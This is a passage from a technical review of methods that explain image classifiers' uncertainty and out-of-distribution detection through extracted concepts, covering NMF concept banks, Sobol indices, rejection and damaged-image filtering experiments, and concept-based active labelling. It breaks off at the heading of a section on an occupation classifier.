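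| Detector | Classification completeness, concepts learned for the classifier | Detection completeness, same concepts | Detection completeness, concepts learned for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.977 | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.977 | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.988 | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.977 | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.990 | 0.715 | 0.961 |

Concepts that captured almost everything the classifier needed to pick a label left out much of what the detectors needed. This is the paper's best evidence for extracting separate concepts to explain uncertainty. The MSP row is especially strong evidence because MSP's score is a crude measure of uncertainty. Training on the detectors' scores was bound to help, but the gain carried over to a collection not used in the training. A trained network does the rebuilding when completeness is measured, so a high value shows that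 the concept scores contain the information, but a person who reads the concepts' names may still not get it.

The concept names come from examples, such as a set of photographs that the classifier had all labelled "Dolphin". To find the concepts that mattered most to the Energy detector, Choi and colleagues used Shapley values to divide completeness among the concepts. The top two looked to them like "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". They then averaged the concept scores of familiar dolphin photographs that the detector had correctly accepted, and found that it accepted other inputs when their scores resembled this average and rejected them otherwise. Choi and colleagues consider both concepts intuitive, but a detector that relies on the sea might reject a dolphin in an indoor tank.

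The explanations also helped to understand the detector's mistakes. The detector had accepted one picture from the collection of places as a collie, and the picture scored high for "furry dog skin" because it contained dog fur. In another case, the classifier labelled a horse "Collie", and the detector rejected it. The horse also scored unusually on the concepts typical of horses, so Choi and colleagues suggest adding horses with black and white hair to the training set. They did not try this, and they left a user study to others.

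### The same procedure applied to data that change over time

A group at Bielefeld University used a simpler method that needs neither a detector nor a separate collection of OOD inputs. They divide the inputs into two groups, extract concepts from each group separately, and measure which concepts matter for telling the groups apart. In *Conceptualizing Concept Drift* (April 2025), Roberts, Hinder and colleagues applied this method to concept drift, which is a change in the data over time. ("Concept" here is unrelated to concept vectors.) They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to tell whether a picture came from before or after the change, then explained the forest's output.

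One case study used a stream of 500 pictures of wolves and foxes that changed partway through. Red wolves and arctic foxes appeared only before the change, and white wolves and grey foxes only after it. The concepts found only before the change looked like a red wolf's body and an arctic fox's head and fur, while those found only afterwards looked like a white wolf's head and body and a grey fox's body. The researchers had created the change themselves, so they could confirm that these concepts were right. This check is seldom possible with real uncertain inputs.

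### Splitting the inputs by uncertainty

To explain uncertainty, Roberts and colleagues replace "before" and "after" with "certain" and "uncertain". They start with a trained classifier and a set of inputs, usually ones not used in training. They run Monte Carlo dropout on each input to compute its uncertainty u, which can be the total entropy or either of its two parts.

The next step turns u into a probability of belonging to the uncertain group. Roberts and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the values of u as draws from two bell curves, and call the curve with the higher mean "uncertain". They then give the two curves equal weight, whatever the sizes of the groups. The score of an input is

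f(u) = N(u; μ_U, σ_U) / [N(u; μ_U, σ_U) + N(u; μ_C, σ_C)],

where N(u; μ, σ) is the height at u of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the subscripts U and C stand for uncertain and certain.

Suppose that the means are 0.2 and 1.2 bits and both standard deviations are 0.3. The formula then simplifies to

f(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−11.1(u − 0.7))),

which gives these scores:

| Uncertainty u (bits) | Score f |
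|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.004 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.996 |
| 1.5 | 0.9999 |
| 2.0 | 0.9999995 |

Equal weights move borderline inputs into the uncertain group. If nine inputs in ten belonged to the certain group and the curves kept weights of 0.9 and 0.1, an input at 0.9 bits would score 0.51 instead of 0.90. Equal weights give the next step more uncertain inputs to work with, but f is then no longer the probability that an input from this collection belongs to the uncertain group.

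### Factorising the activations

Roberts and colleagues cut the inputs into patches and run the patches through an encoder, a network that turns each patch into a list of activations. The activations must not be negative, which is easy to arrange because many networks already set negative values to zero at some layers. Stacking the lists gives a matrix A with one row per patch. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then looks for two smaller matrices, W and V, that solve

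minimise ‖A − W Vᵀ‖² subject to W ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Each column of V is a concept, expressed as a direction in the space of activations. Each row of W lists how much of every concept one patch contains.

Three patches with three activations each are enough for an example:

| Patch | Activations | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
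|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | (0, 2, 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Fur and snow | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |

With concept 1 = (2, 1, 0) and concept 2 = (0, 1, 2), the amounts reproduce all three patches exactly. For example, the snow patch is twice concept 2. The algorithm uses only the activations, so an analyst has to name the concepts "fur" and "snow" by looking at the patches with the largest amounts of each. The scale of a concept is arbitrary, because doubling concept 2 and halving its amounts would give the same activations. Amounts of different concepts are therefore not comparable until somebody fixes their scales.

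Because W and V have no negative entries, concepts can only add to one another. This tends to produce recognisable parts, which is the main attraction of NMF here. However, NMF's objective is only to reconstruct the activations, without regard to uncertainty. Grass in the background of many uncertain images can therefore take up a concept even if it has no effect on the classifier's output, while a detail that makes the classifier uncertain may be too rare to get one. The concept vectors of Kim and colleagues are instead limited to concepts for which an analyst has collected examples.

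Roberts and colleagues run NMF separately on patches from the uncertain and certain groups, which gives two concept banks, V_UNC and V_CER. A concept in the uncertain bank recurs in uncertain inputs but does not necessarily cause their uncertainty. For example, the same fur concept could easily appear in both banks.

### Scoring the concepts

The total Sobol index is meant to show which concepts the uncertainty depends on. For one input, the method changes the amounts of the concepts at random, rebuilds the activations and records how much the score f varies. In general terms, let Y be the output and let m₁, …, m_d be the random masks that reduce or remove the d concepts. The total Sobol index of concept i is

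Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the variance from changing concept i while the other concepts stay fixed, averaged over many settings of the others. It therefore includes the concept's interactions with the rest. The denominator is the variance when all the concepts change at once.

Take a picture with two concepts, fur and head, each of which the method keeps or removes with equal probability. For the moment, let Y be the uncertainty itself:

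| Concepts left | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|
| Fur and head | 2.0 |
| Head only | 1.5 |
| Fur only | 1.9 |
| Neither | 1.4 |

Removing the fur always lowers the uncertainty by 0.5 bits, a variance of 0.25² = 0.0625. Removing the head lowers it by 0.1 bits, a variance of 0.0025. The total variance is 0.065, so the indices are 0.96 for fur and 0.04 for the head. With dozens of concepts there are too many combinations to try, so the variances have to be estimated from a sample of masks.

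A Sobol index shows how much a concept affects the uncertainty, but not whether it raises or lowers it. If removing the fur had *raised* the uncertainty by 0.5 bits each time, its index would still be 0.96. The Shapley values of Watson and colleagues could show that a dog's ears reduced the uncertainty and its coat increased it, while a Sobol index would only show that both mattered. Someone who concludes from such an index that "the classifier is uncertain because of the fur" may be wrong, since the fur may be reducing the uncertainty. This is easy to check by removing the concept and seeing whether the uncertainty rises or falls.

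The indices of one input form its local explanation. Roberts and colleagues supplement them with a map of where in the picture each important concept appears. For a global explanation they average the local scores over each group:

e_UNC = (1/n_UNC) Σ e(xᵢ), summed over the uncertain inputs,

and likewise for the certain ones. The drift paper by Roberts and colleagues has another summary, which records for each concept the share of inputs in which it is the *most* important one. If concept A scores 0.6 in one picture out of ten and 0 in the rest, while concept B scores 0.06 in all ten, their averages are equal. Counting gives A a share of 0.1 and B a share of 0.9, although it hides how weak B is.

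The drift experiments suggest that the top concept often carries most of the information. In two streams of pictures, a simple rule that used only each picture's most important concept agreed with the random forest 83% and 85% of the time. Its accuracy was 79% and 77%, compared with 82% and 79% for the forest. Uncertain inputs may be harder to summarise with one concept, since a conflict between two concepts can make a classifier uncertain.

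### Two explanations of the white wolf

The network that misclassified the white wolf as a Samoyed was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, adapted to the dog breeds in the ImageWoof dataset. Roberts and colleagues interpret their two explanations to mean that the network chose its label because it detected parts of a Samoyed, and was uncertain because it detected parts of a wolf. This may be correct, but they interpret the same legs as a Samoyed's in one explanation and as a wolf's in the other.

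Part of the difference may come from the concept banks. Usually, the concepts for a prediction come from pictures the classifier gave the same label, so the concepts for "Samoyed" would almost have to look like parts of a Samoyed. The concepts for uncertainty come from the uncertain pictures, which presumably included other wolves. A search of these two collections could return Samoyed legs from one and wolf legs from the other even if the network responded to both in the same way. One could test this by scoring the concepts from both banks for their effect on both the prediction and the uncertainty. If the wolf concepts affected the uncertainty but hardly affected the choice of "Samoyed", the account would be much more convincing.

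The example may also be easier than most. ImageWoof is a small part of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and the drift paper's white wolves also come from ImageNet. If the ResNet-50 was trained on all of ImageNet before its adaptation, as such networks usually are, its training data included white wolves with the correct label. The adaptation removed "white wolf" from the possible answers, but the encoder could still have represented the animal distinctly enough for NMF to find it. An animal absent from all the training data might well come out as a mixture of dog parts.

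### When an input is already very uncertain

The S-shaped curve of f causes a problem for the inputs that most need an explanation. This is an inference from the formulas, using the same two bell curves as before, not a result that Roberts and colleagues report.

Removing the fur in the earlier example lowers the uncertainty by a quarter, from 2.0 to 1.5 bits, but the score f falls by only about 0.00014, from 0.9999995 to 0.99986. For an input at 0.9 bits, the same half-bit reduction lowers f from 0.90 to 0.03, a fall more than 6,000 times as large. The method explains f, which barely differs between very uncertain inputs.

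One might expect the Sobol index to correct for this, because it divides by the total variance. It corrects for the small size of the changes but not for their distortion:

| Concepts left | Uncertainty (bits) | Score f |
|---|---|---|
| Fur and head | 2.0 | 0.9999995 |
| Head only | 1.5 | 0.99986 |
| Fur only | 1.9 | 0.9999984 |
| Neither | 1.4 | 0.99958 |

Computing the indices from f instead of the uncertainty lowers the fur's index from 0.96 to 0.83 and raises the head's from 0.04 to 0.34. (They add up to more than 1 because a total index counts an interaction toward both concepts.) The head's effect on the uncertainty is still 0.1 bits. Near the top of the curve, f depends almost entirely on the combinations that reduce the uncertainty most, so the head's index comes from the case in which the fur is already gone.

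The variances are also so small that noise could obscure them. If each evaluation uses new dropout passes, the entropy will vary slightly by chance. When the entropy is 1.5 bits, an error of 0.1 bits can change f by 0.00028, twice the effect of removing the fur from the full picture.

Roberts and colleagues themselves suspect an earlier step, the uncertainty measure, which may vary little in very uncertain inputs even before f flattens it. This is plausible because entropy changes slowly near its maximum. With ten equally likely labels, moving 5 percentage points of probability from one label to another lowers the entropy by only 0.04 bits, whereas moving 5 points from a label with probability 1 to another label raises it by 0.29 bits.

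Both effects could occur at once, but they would need different fixes. In the example, f is almost flat from about 1.2 bits upwards, far below the maximum of 3.32 bits for ten labels. One could avoid this by explaining the uncertainty directly, or by explaining the log-odds ln(f/(1 − f)), which here equals 11.1(u − 0.7) and recovers the indices of 0.96 and 0.04. Neither would help with an input whose entropy is close to the maximum, where it hardly changes. Roberts and colleagues say they plan to work on the importance scores, and have not tested alternatives.

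### Choices that affect the answer

A mixture with two curves always splits the inputs into two groups. Even if a classifier is confident about every input, with entropies between 0 and 0.3 bits, the method still labels some inputs uncertain and extracts concepts from them. If there are really three groups, such as clear pictures, ambiguous pictures and pictures of unknown animals, it merges two of them. "Uncertain" therefore means uncertain compared with the rest of the collection, and adding new inputs can change an old input's group.

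The curve of f may not be S-shaped. With means of 0.2 and 1.2 bits as before, but a standard deviation of 0.6 for the certain group and 0.3 for the uncertain one, f is 0.84 at 2.0 bits and only 0.21 at 2.5. The method would then classify the most uncertain inputs as certain, because the certain group's wider bell curve is the higher of the two at 2.5 bits. Roberts and colleagues describe their f as a sigmoid, so they presumably avoided this problem, but anyone applying the method to new data should plot f first.

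Roberts and colleagues used one fixed patch size throughout and acknowledge that the concepts may miss pixel-level details. In the drift paper the size was 100, or roughly 25%, which they chose as a compromise between performance and interpretability. A patch that large can easily show a wolf's head or an area of blur, but a small collar tag would share the patch with a lot of fur. Patches also separate things that are odd only in combination. If a picture is confusing because a dog's head sits on what looks like a fox's body, each patch may look ordinary.

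The number of concepts must be chosen before running NMF, and the method doesn't determine it. For one experiment, Roberts and colleagues extracted 55 concepts from the certain group and 35 from the uncertain group, while the drift paper used 10 for each. Using too few may combine a wolf's fur and a patch of snow into one concept, while using too many may split the fur into several near-copies. Removing one of those copies will have little effect as long as the others remain. When Choi and colleagues asked for 100 concepts, training for the classifier alone produced such duplicates and only 44 distinct concepts, whereas their own objective produced 100 distinct ones.

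A cause of uncertainty has to recur often enough to be included in the concept bank. A single white wolf among a thousand pictures of dogs would probably not get its own concept, so the method would have to describe it with concepts extracted from the other uncertain pictures.

The masks can only reduce or remove concepts that are present, so they cannot attribute uncertainty to a missing one. If the classifier is unsure about a picture of a dog because the head is outside the frame, "head" gets an index of zero. Bley and colleagues' method had the same problem with features whose value was zero.

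To score a concept, the method has to trace how a change in the concept's amount affects the uncertainty. The changed amounts give new activations, which the last part of the classifier turns into probabilities. The probabilities from several dropout passes give an entropy, which in turn gives f. This works if the method uses the classifier's own encoder, as it did in the experiment on filtering damaged images. There, Roberts and colleagues kept a pretrained ResNet-50 fixed and trained only a new classification head on the dog breeds.

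Their general description, however, allows any foundation model (a large network trained on broad data for many uses) as the encoder. If the classifier is a different network, it cannot take the foundation model's activations as input, so the method doesn't work. One could train a third model to predict the classifier's uncertainty from those activations, but the Sobol indices would then explain the third model. The concepts would describe how another network represents the inputs on which the classifier is unsure. That might be useful for sorting images, but it wouldn't show what the classifier responded to. The drift paper avoids this problem because its random forest takes the encoder's activations directly as input.

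Even with the right encoder, dropout may affect only part of the network. A standard ResNet-50 has no dropout, so in the filtering experiment the random variation presumably came from the new head. Disagreement between the passes would then not reflect what the fixed encoder had failed to learn, and a method that explained epistemic uncertainty from that disagreement would miss it.

The rebuilt activations are also an approximation. In the drift paper, the random forest gave the same answer on the original and rebuilt activations for 89% of the pictures when all the concepts were used. The same test would be worth running on f, comparing its uncertainty before and after rebuilding. This would amount to applying Choi and colleagues' completeness to uncertainty instead of OOD detection. If rebuilding a wolf picture's activations from 35 concepts lowered the uncertainty from 2.0 bits to 0.5,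 the indices would explain a version of the picture that the classifier was no longer unsure about.

### Later work from Bielefeld

*Conceptualizing Uncertainty* first appeared as a preprint in March 2025. The published version is probably a paper by the same five authors that Bielefeld University lists in the proceedings of ICANN 2026, a neural networks conference held in Padua in September 2026.

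The group has also advertised a student project that would change how the explanation works. Bielefeld University's *Explainable Uncertainty with Concept Activation Vectors* proposes using the original model's concept importances to build a second, transparent model. This would be a generalized additive model, in which each concept contributes separately to the score of each class. Uncertainty would then appear as "Concept Competition", when an input activates concepts that belong to conflicting classes. If a white coat added 2 points to "Samoyed" and a narrow muzzle added 2 points to another breed, a user could see that the two breeds were tied and which concepts caused the tie.

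Unlike a Sobol index, such contributions would have a sign and belong to a particular class. They would also remain informative at an exact tie, where the entropy is flat. But the second model would have to reproduce the original's uncertainty as well as its labels, and Choi and colleagues' results show that concepts can reproduce one without the other. The white wolf would be a hard case because a classifier with ten breeds of dog has no "wolf" score to which a wolf's head could contribute, so the competition could only be between breeds.

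## Rejecting uncertain images and filtering damaged ones

When a classifier is unsure about an input, it can reject it and leave it to a person or another system. Roberts and colleagues tested their concepts on images in two experiments, one on choosing which images a classifier should reject and one on separating damaged pictures from pictures of unfamiliar things. Nobody knows for certain what causes the uncertainty in a real photograph, so both experiments test the explanations indirectly, by measuring whether the concepts lead to better decisions.

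### Accuracy-rejection curves

A rejection rule puts the inputs in order, from the first to reject to the last. An accuracy-rejection curve shows how good the order is by plotting the accuracy on the remaining inputs against the percentage rejected. Say a classifier labels five pictures and its answers, from the most uncertain to the least, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. Rejecting the pictures in that order gives:

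| Rejected | Remaining | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Accuracy drops at the second rejection because the classifier had labelled that picture correctly. The average of the five accuracies is 80%, which is roughly the area under the curve. Rejecting both misclassified pictures first would give an average of 87%, the highest possible for this set.

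The area gives equal weight to every rejection rate, including rates that nobody would use. A clinic with enough staff to check 30% of its scans needs high accuracy when 30% are rejected, and the rule with the largest area may not be the best one at that rate.

### Using concepts to choose what to reject

Roberts and colleagues did 20 runs with a pretrained ResNet-50, using 1,000 images in each. Of these, 600 came from ten of the twenty ImageNet classes in two small datasets, ImageWoof and Imagenette. The other 400 were OOD images from NINCO, whose pictures show nothing from ImageNet's classes. The runs used 55 concepts from the certain group and 35 from the uncertain group.

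No label is right for an OOD image, so each one presumably counts as an error for as long as it remains. Even a classifier that got all 600 familiar images right would then start at 60% accuracy. Rejecting images at random would leave it there, for an area of 0.60. A perfect rule would reject the 400 OOD images first and reach 100% accuracy at a rejection rate of 40%, for an area of

0.6 + 0.6 · ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.91.

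The curve therefore mostly measures how well a rule finds OOD images. Mistakes on familiar images also affect it, but there must have been far fewer of them unless the classifier was very poor.

Three baselines reject the images with the highest total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Both concept rules start from an image's top concept, the one most present in the image across both concept banks. The concept-only rule uses the top concept's global importance. It first rejects images whose top concept comes from the uncertain bank, in order of importance, and keeps those whose top concept comes from the certain bank for longer. The weighted rule combines the source of the top concept with f, the image's score for belonging to the uncertain group.

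The weighted rule had the largest average area. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods run by run, gave a p-value below 10⁻⁶ for its advantage over total entropy. With 20 runs, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 1/2²⁰, or about 0.95 × 10⁻⁶, and the next smallest is twice that. So if the test compared the areas from the 20 runs, the weighted rule must have had the larger area in every run. The p-value would be the same even if its area had been only slightly larger each time.

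The concept-only rule did better than the baselines at medium rejection rates and worse at high ones. Roberts and colleagues also plotted the share of OOD images among those not yet rejected. Total entropy, aleatoric uncertainty and the weighted rule performed about equally well up to a rejection rate of about 20%. Beyond that, both concept rules removed more OOD images than the baselines. Roberts and colleagues give this as the reason concepts improve rejection.

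If that advantage held at high rejection rates, the concept-only rule kept fewer OOD images there than the baselines but still had lower accuracy, so it must have kept more familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled. Suppose 200 images remain. An entropy rule might keep 10 OOD images and 190 correctly labelled familiar ones, for an accuracy of 95%. The concept-only rule might keep 4 OOD images and 196 familiar ones, of which 14 are mislabelled, for an accuracy of 91%. A concept such as "dog's muzzle" is good evidence that a picture shows a dog, but it may not help much to tell whether the classifier chose the right breed. The entropy carries information about the breed, which would explain why combining the two worked best.

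### Multiplying or adding

The description of the weighted rule is ambiguous. Roberts and colleagues write that they weight f "with +1 or -1", depending on which bank the top concept comes from, and reject the highest values first. Weighting normally means multiplying, but they could also have added the number. Four images are enough to show the difference:

| Image | Score f | Bank of top concept | f multiplied | f added |
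|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | uncertain | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.6 | uncertain | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.4 | certain | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | certain | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The adding rule rejects the images in the order A, B, C, D. The multiplying rule rejects them in the order A, B, D, C, because the minus sign reverses the order of the images with a certain top concept. At a rejection rate of 75%, the multiplying rule would keep only C, although the classifier's uncertainty is much lower for D.

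Multiplying would therefore make the rule worst at high rejection rates, where it would keep the most doubtful of the remaining images. The good overall result fits adding better but doesn't rule out multiplying, since a large enough gain at low and medium rates could outweigh the loss at high rates. The March 2025 preprint states that the code will be released on acceptance, and the code would show which operation was used. Anyone who reimplements the method from the text should add rather than multiply.

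### Why the weighted rule helps

On either reading, f lies between 0 and 1, so the rule rejects every image with an uncertain top concept before any image with a certain top concept. For example, it rejects an image with f = 0.1 and an uncertain top concept before an image with f = 0.9 and a certain top concept. The rule uses the concepts only to check whether an image's strongest pattern came from the uncertain bank. It doesn't use what the concept looks like or how strongly it affects the uncertainty.

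This can still help a great deal. Suppose the classifier is unsure about most pictures of jellyfish but labels one of them "parachute" with high confidence. An entropy rule would keep that picture. If the uncertain bank contains a jellyfish concept from the other pictures, the weighted rule will reject the confident one along with them. In effect, the rule corrects an image's uncertainty using the uncertainty of similar images.

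A rule could do that without concepts. The baselines use only the classifier's output probabilities, while the concept rules also use its internal activations, which contain far more information. The Mahalanobis detector, one of the five that Choi and colleagues explained, also uses activations, measuring how far an input's activations lie from the averages of the known classes. One could also average each image's entropy with that of its nearest neighbours. The experiment didn't compare the concept rules with such methods, so it shows that activations help to find OOD images, but not that the concepts are needed.

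Choosing the top concept also has a technical weakness. NMF does not fix the scale of each concept, so a concept with a short vector ranks first more often. Scaling all the concept vectors to the same length would remove the problem, but Roberts and colleagues do not mention doing so. They ran NMF separately on the two groups, so a difference in scale between the two banks could change the rule's decision for many images.

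The concepts also came from the same images that the rules then sorted. This is legitimate because the extraction uses no labels, but it gives the concept rules an advantage they might not have in practice. They need a batch of images, while an entropy rule can be applied to each image as it arrives. With 400 OOD images among 1,000, the uncertain bank was bound to contain patterns from many of them. Roberts and colleagues also ran the experiment with 20% OOD images, which is still probably a higher share than most classifiers receive. With ten OOD images in a thousand, each of a different kind, the uncertain bank would hold mostly patterns from difficult familiar images. A stricter test would extract the concepts from one batch and use them to sort the next.

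### Separating damaged images from unfamiliar ones

The second experiment is motivated by a problem in active learning, in which developers choose which examples to label next, often those the model is most uncertain about. Some show something new and are worth labelling, but others are too blurred or noisy to be useful for training. Both kinds can have high entropy, so a list of the most uncertain images mixes them.

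Roberts and colleagues recreated this situation with their ten-breed dog classifier. They took 1,000 test images of dogs, damaged 10% of them with one kind of noise, and added 150 NINCO images of unknown classes. They wanted to filter out the damaged images while keeping the unfamiliar ones. They ran the experiment 20 times for each of six kinds of damage.

In the intended procedure, a person marks the concepts in the uncertain bank that show damage, such as a patch of blur. For each image, the method then adds up either the amounts of the marked concepts (the activations) or their importance scores, and filters out the images with the highest totals. The baselines filter out the most uncertain images.

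The score is again an area under a curve. This curve plots the share of informative images among those kept against the percentage of the uncertain group kept, and higher is better. The averages over 20 runs were:

| Damage | Total entropy | Epistemic uncertainty | Concept importances | Concept activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 79.6 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 89.0 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 77.2 | 76.7 | 85.4 | 88.9 |
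| Gaussian noise | 82.3 | 70.8 | 85.1 | 88.8 |
| Motion blur | 77.5 | 80.4 | 87.0 | 89.2 |
| Radial blur | 82.2 | 73.1 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| Wave noise | 80.8 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| Average | 79.9 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 88.4 |

Aleatoric uncertainty stayed within 0.7 points of total entropy. Both concept methods beat every baseline on every kind of damage, though on wave noise the lead over epistemic uncertainty was only half a point, well within the variation between runs. Results for the activations varied most on radial blur, averaging 86.2 with a spread of ±4.9. If that spread is a standard deviation, the standard error over 20 runs is about 1.1 points, so the 4-point lead over total entropy is probably real.

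How good a score is depends on the mix of images in the uncertain group. If the group held exactly the 100 damaged images and the 150 unfamiliar ones, the proportions would be the same as in the rejection experiment, so random filtering would score 60 and perfect filtering about 91. Filtering by the activations would then be close to perfect. But the group probably also included some clean pictures of dogs. With 100 of those, random filtering would score 71 and perfect filtering 95, and total entropy's score of 79.9 would look much weaker.

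Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were similarly good at filtering out damaged images on average (79.9 and 78.5), and epistemic uncertainty did better on Gaussian blur, motion blur and wave noise. In theory, aleatoric uncertainty should be the better filter because it should be high for blurred images, while epistemic uncertainty should be highest for the unknown classes, which are the images worth keeping. One likely reason for the result is that a badly distorted dog is also unlike anything in the training data, and a network trained on distorted dogs might recognise it, so its epistemic uncertainty can be high too. Developers therefore can't rely on the aleatoric–epistemic split to separate damaged images from new ones.

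The results for the two concept methods also cast some doubt on whether the approach explains *uncertainty*. The importances, which measure a concept's effect on the uncertainty, did worse than the activations on five kinds of damage and tied on the sixth, perhaps because the uncertainty barely changes in very uncertain inputs. The activations measure only how much blur or noise an image contains, so the better version of the filter uses uncertainty only to choose which images to extract concepts from. Its success is good evidence that the uncertain bank contained recognisable damage, but not that the damage made the classifier uncertain.

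### The simulated inspector

In this experiment, Roberts and colleagues simulated the human inspector with a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They trained it to recognise noise from how much of each concept an image patch contained, which required patches already labelled as noisy or clean.

The baselines had no such labels. The table therefore compares filters that used a trained noise detector with filters that had no information about noise, and one would expect the first kind to do better. Using the labels also conflicts with the experiment's stated aim of filtering out damage "without having explicit knowledge about the noise beforehand". Roberts and colleagues also don't specify whether the labelled patches came from the same images that the method later sorted.

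A fairer comparison would give every method the same labels, for example by training the same logistic regression directly on the network's activations, without NMF. If that also scored about 88, the concepts would add nothing to the filtering. They would still have an important practical use, because a person can look at 35 concepts and mark the blurred ones but could not do that with thousands of raw activations. This makes the human step the most interesting part of the method, but the experiment did not include it.

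A real inspector might do worse than the simulated one. Heavy salt-and-pepper noise is easy to see in a patch, but a slightly blurred patch of fur may look like ordinary soft fur. NMF may also produce a concept that is part blur and part white coat. Marking that concept as damage would discard clean pictures of Samoyeds, while leaving it unmarked would let blurred pictures through. But a person could also recognise kinds of damage that no one had thought to label, such as a cracked lens. A small study would be enough to test how well people do this. It would show several people example patches for each concept, ask them to mark the concepts that represent damage, and run the filter with their choices.

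Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024) give people a different task in a method they call a conceptual safeguard. Their classifier predicts whether certain concepts are present, then predicts the label from the concepts, and abstains when it is too uncertain. A person can then confirm an uncertain concept in that input, for example that a bird has a striped wing, and this may be enough for the classifier to answer. The aim is to answer more cases while keeping accuracy above a set minimum. The work grows with the number of rejected inputs, whereas the inspector of Roberts and colleagues would judge each concept once for the whole batch. But a mistake in using the safeguard affects only one input, rather than every image that contains the concept, as it would with the inspector.

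### Whether anyone retrained the classifier

Roberts and colleagues present the filter as a way to build better sets of images for retraining, and they claim in the abstract that they used the explanations to "refine and improve our model". But neither image experiment changed the classifier. In the rejection experiment, the classifier labelled fewer images. In the filtering experiment, they counted how many of the selected images were undamaged, but did not retrain a model on the selection.

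It is plausible but not certain that undamaged images are more useful for retraining. A picture so blurred that nobody can name the breed is useless for supervised training. But engineers often blur training images or add noise to them on purpose, because this can make a network more robust to poor pictures. The damaged images in this experiment showed dogs of known breeds, so they might have been more useful than the clean ones if the classifier were going to work with a shaky camera. The NINCO images are clear, but they show nothing that a classifier of ten dog breeds has a label for, so its developers would have to add new classes before they could use them.

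The potential gain from filtering is also limited. Suppose there is money to label 100 of the 250 uncertain images, of which 100 are damaged and 150 are unfamiliar. A random choice would contain about 60 usable images, and a perfect filter would provide 100. Only retraining can show whether the 40 extra usable images would noticeably improve the classifier. This would require training a separate copy of the classifier for each way of choosing the 100 images (at random, by entropy, by concept activations), giving each copy the same amount of training, and comparing the copies on a new test set that includes both familiar and new classes.

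Bley and colleagues had earlier retrained on missing images of glasses and hats, but they knew in advance which images to restore. No published study seems yet to have used concepts extracted from a finished classifier's uncertain inputs to decide what to retrain it on, an experiment that would settle the matter.

### Retraining on labels chosen through concepts

Several recent projects retrain models on data chosen through concepts, but their models predict named concepts from the start, so people do not have to interpret extracted patterns. Each model gives an uncertainty for each concept, and the developers collect labels where it is high.

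*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) applies this to concept bottleneck models, which predict the concepts in an image and then use them to predict the label. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction, to decide which concepts people should annotate. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, each image has 39 concepts. The random baseline draws 60 images per round and annotates all their concepts, for 60 × 39 = 2,340 annotations. The active method draws 95 images, with 3,705 possible annotations, but requests only the 2,340 most uncertain and skips the other 37%.

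The comparison changes two things at once, since the active method also spreads its annotations over 95 face images instead of 60. More varied images might improve the model even if the concepts were chosen at random. Picking 2,340 annotations at random from the same 95 images would separate the two effects. According to *Concepts Worth Having*, a larger pool allows a more selective choice but increases the risk of drawing uninformative samples.

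An uncertain concept is not always worth labelling, because it may hardly affect the output. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) accounts for this in a reward model, which scores a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. In each round, the method selects a batch of answer comparisons and concepts, obtains labels for them and retrains the model. One selection rule chooses the concepts with the highest variance. Another also considers how much each concept influences the difference in reward between the two answers. The baseline chooses at random.

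The first two rules can disagree. Suppose "politeness" has a variance of 0.20 and an influence of 0.1, while "factual accuracy" has a variance of 0.10 and an influence of 0.9. The variance rule would select politeness for labeling. If the other rule multiplied variance by influence, politeness would score 0.02 and factual accuracy 0.09, so it would select factual accuracy. The better version of the filter for damaged images resembles the variance rule in that it ignores a concept's effect on the output.

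For text, *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) comes closest to using concepts for both choosing the data and repairing the model. A large language model, the teacher, lays out its reasoning for a classification task as a graph of concepts. A small student model has one predictor for each concept. The method chooses the next texts for the teacher to annotate based on how uncertain the student is about each concept, how well the texts chosen so far cover the data, and how varied their effects on training would be. It gives more weight to concepts central to the graph. After annotation, it retrains only the predictors responsible for most of the error.

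This makes the link between diagnosis and remedy unusually direct. If the student's mistakes on customer complaints came mainly from a predictor for sarcasm, the method would retrain that predictor. A ResNet-50 has no separate part for "wolf's fur" to retrain, so even a correct explanation of its uncertainty would only help choose the images.

All of these methods depend on the model being uncertain about the concepts it gets wrong, which it may not be. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) discusses reasoning shortcuts, where a model gives the right labels for the wrong reasons. For example, a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians could confuse the two and still stop every time it should. The paper reports a 2024 result by Marconato and colleagues that asking people about the most uncertain concepts can correct such shortcuts with fewer annotations, but this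 required a method designed to make the model's concept uncertainty informative. In standard models that combine neural networks with logical rules, it often wasn't, and using it to choose annotations worked less well. If the driving system confidently mistook pedestrians for red lights, its uncertainty would not show that either concept needed checking.

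## A gender-related concept in an occupation classifier

In their third experiment, Roberts and colleagues applied their method to a classifier that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. They looked for concepts related to the classifier's uncertainty and removed one that seemed to represent gender. This slightly improved a measure of bias. It also went further than the image experiments by changing some of the classifier's predictions, although the classifier's weights stayed the same.

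### The biographies and their gender labels

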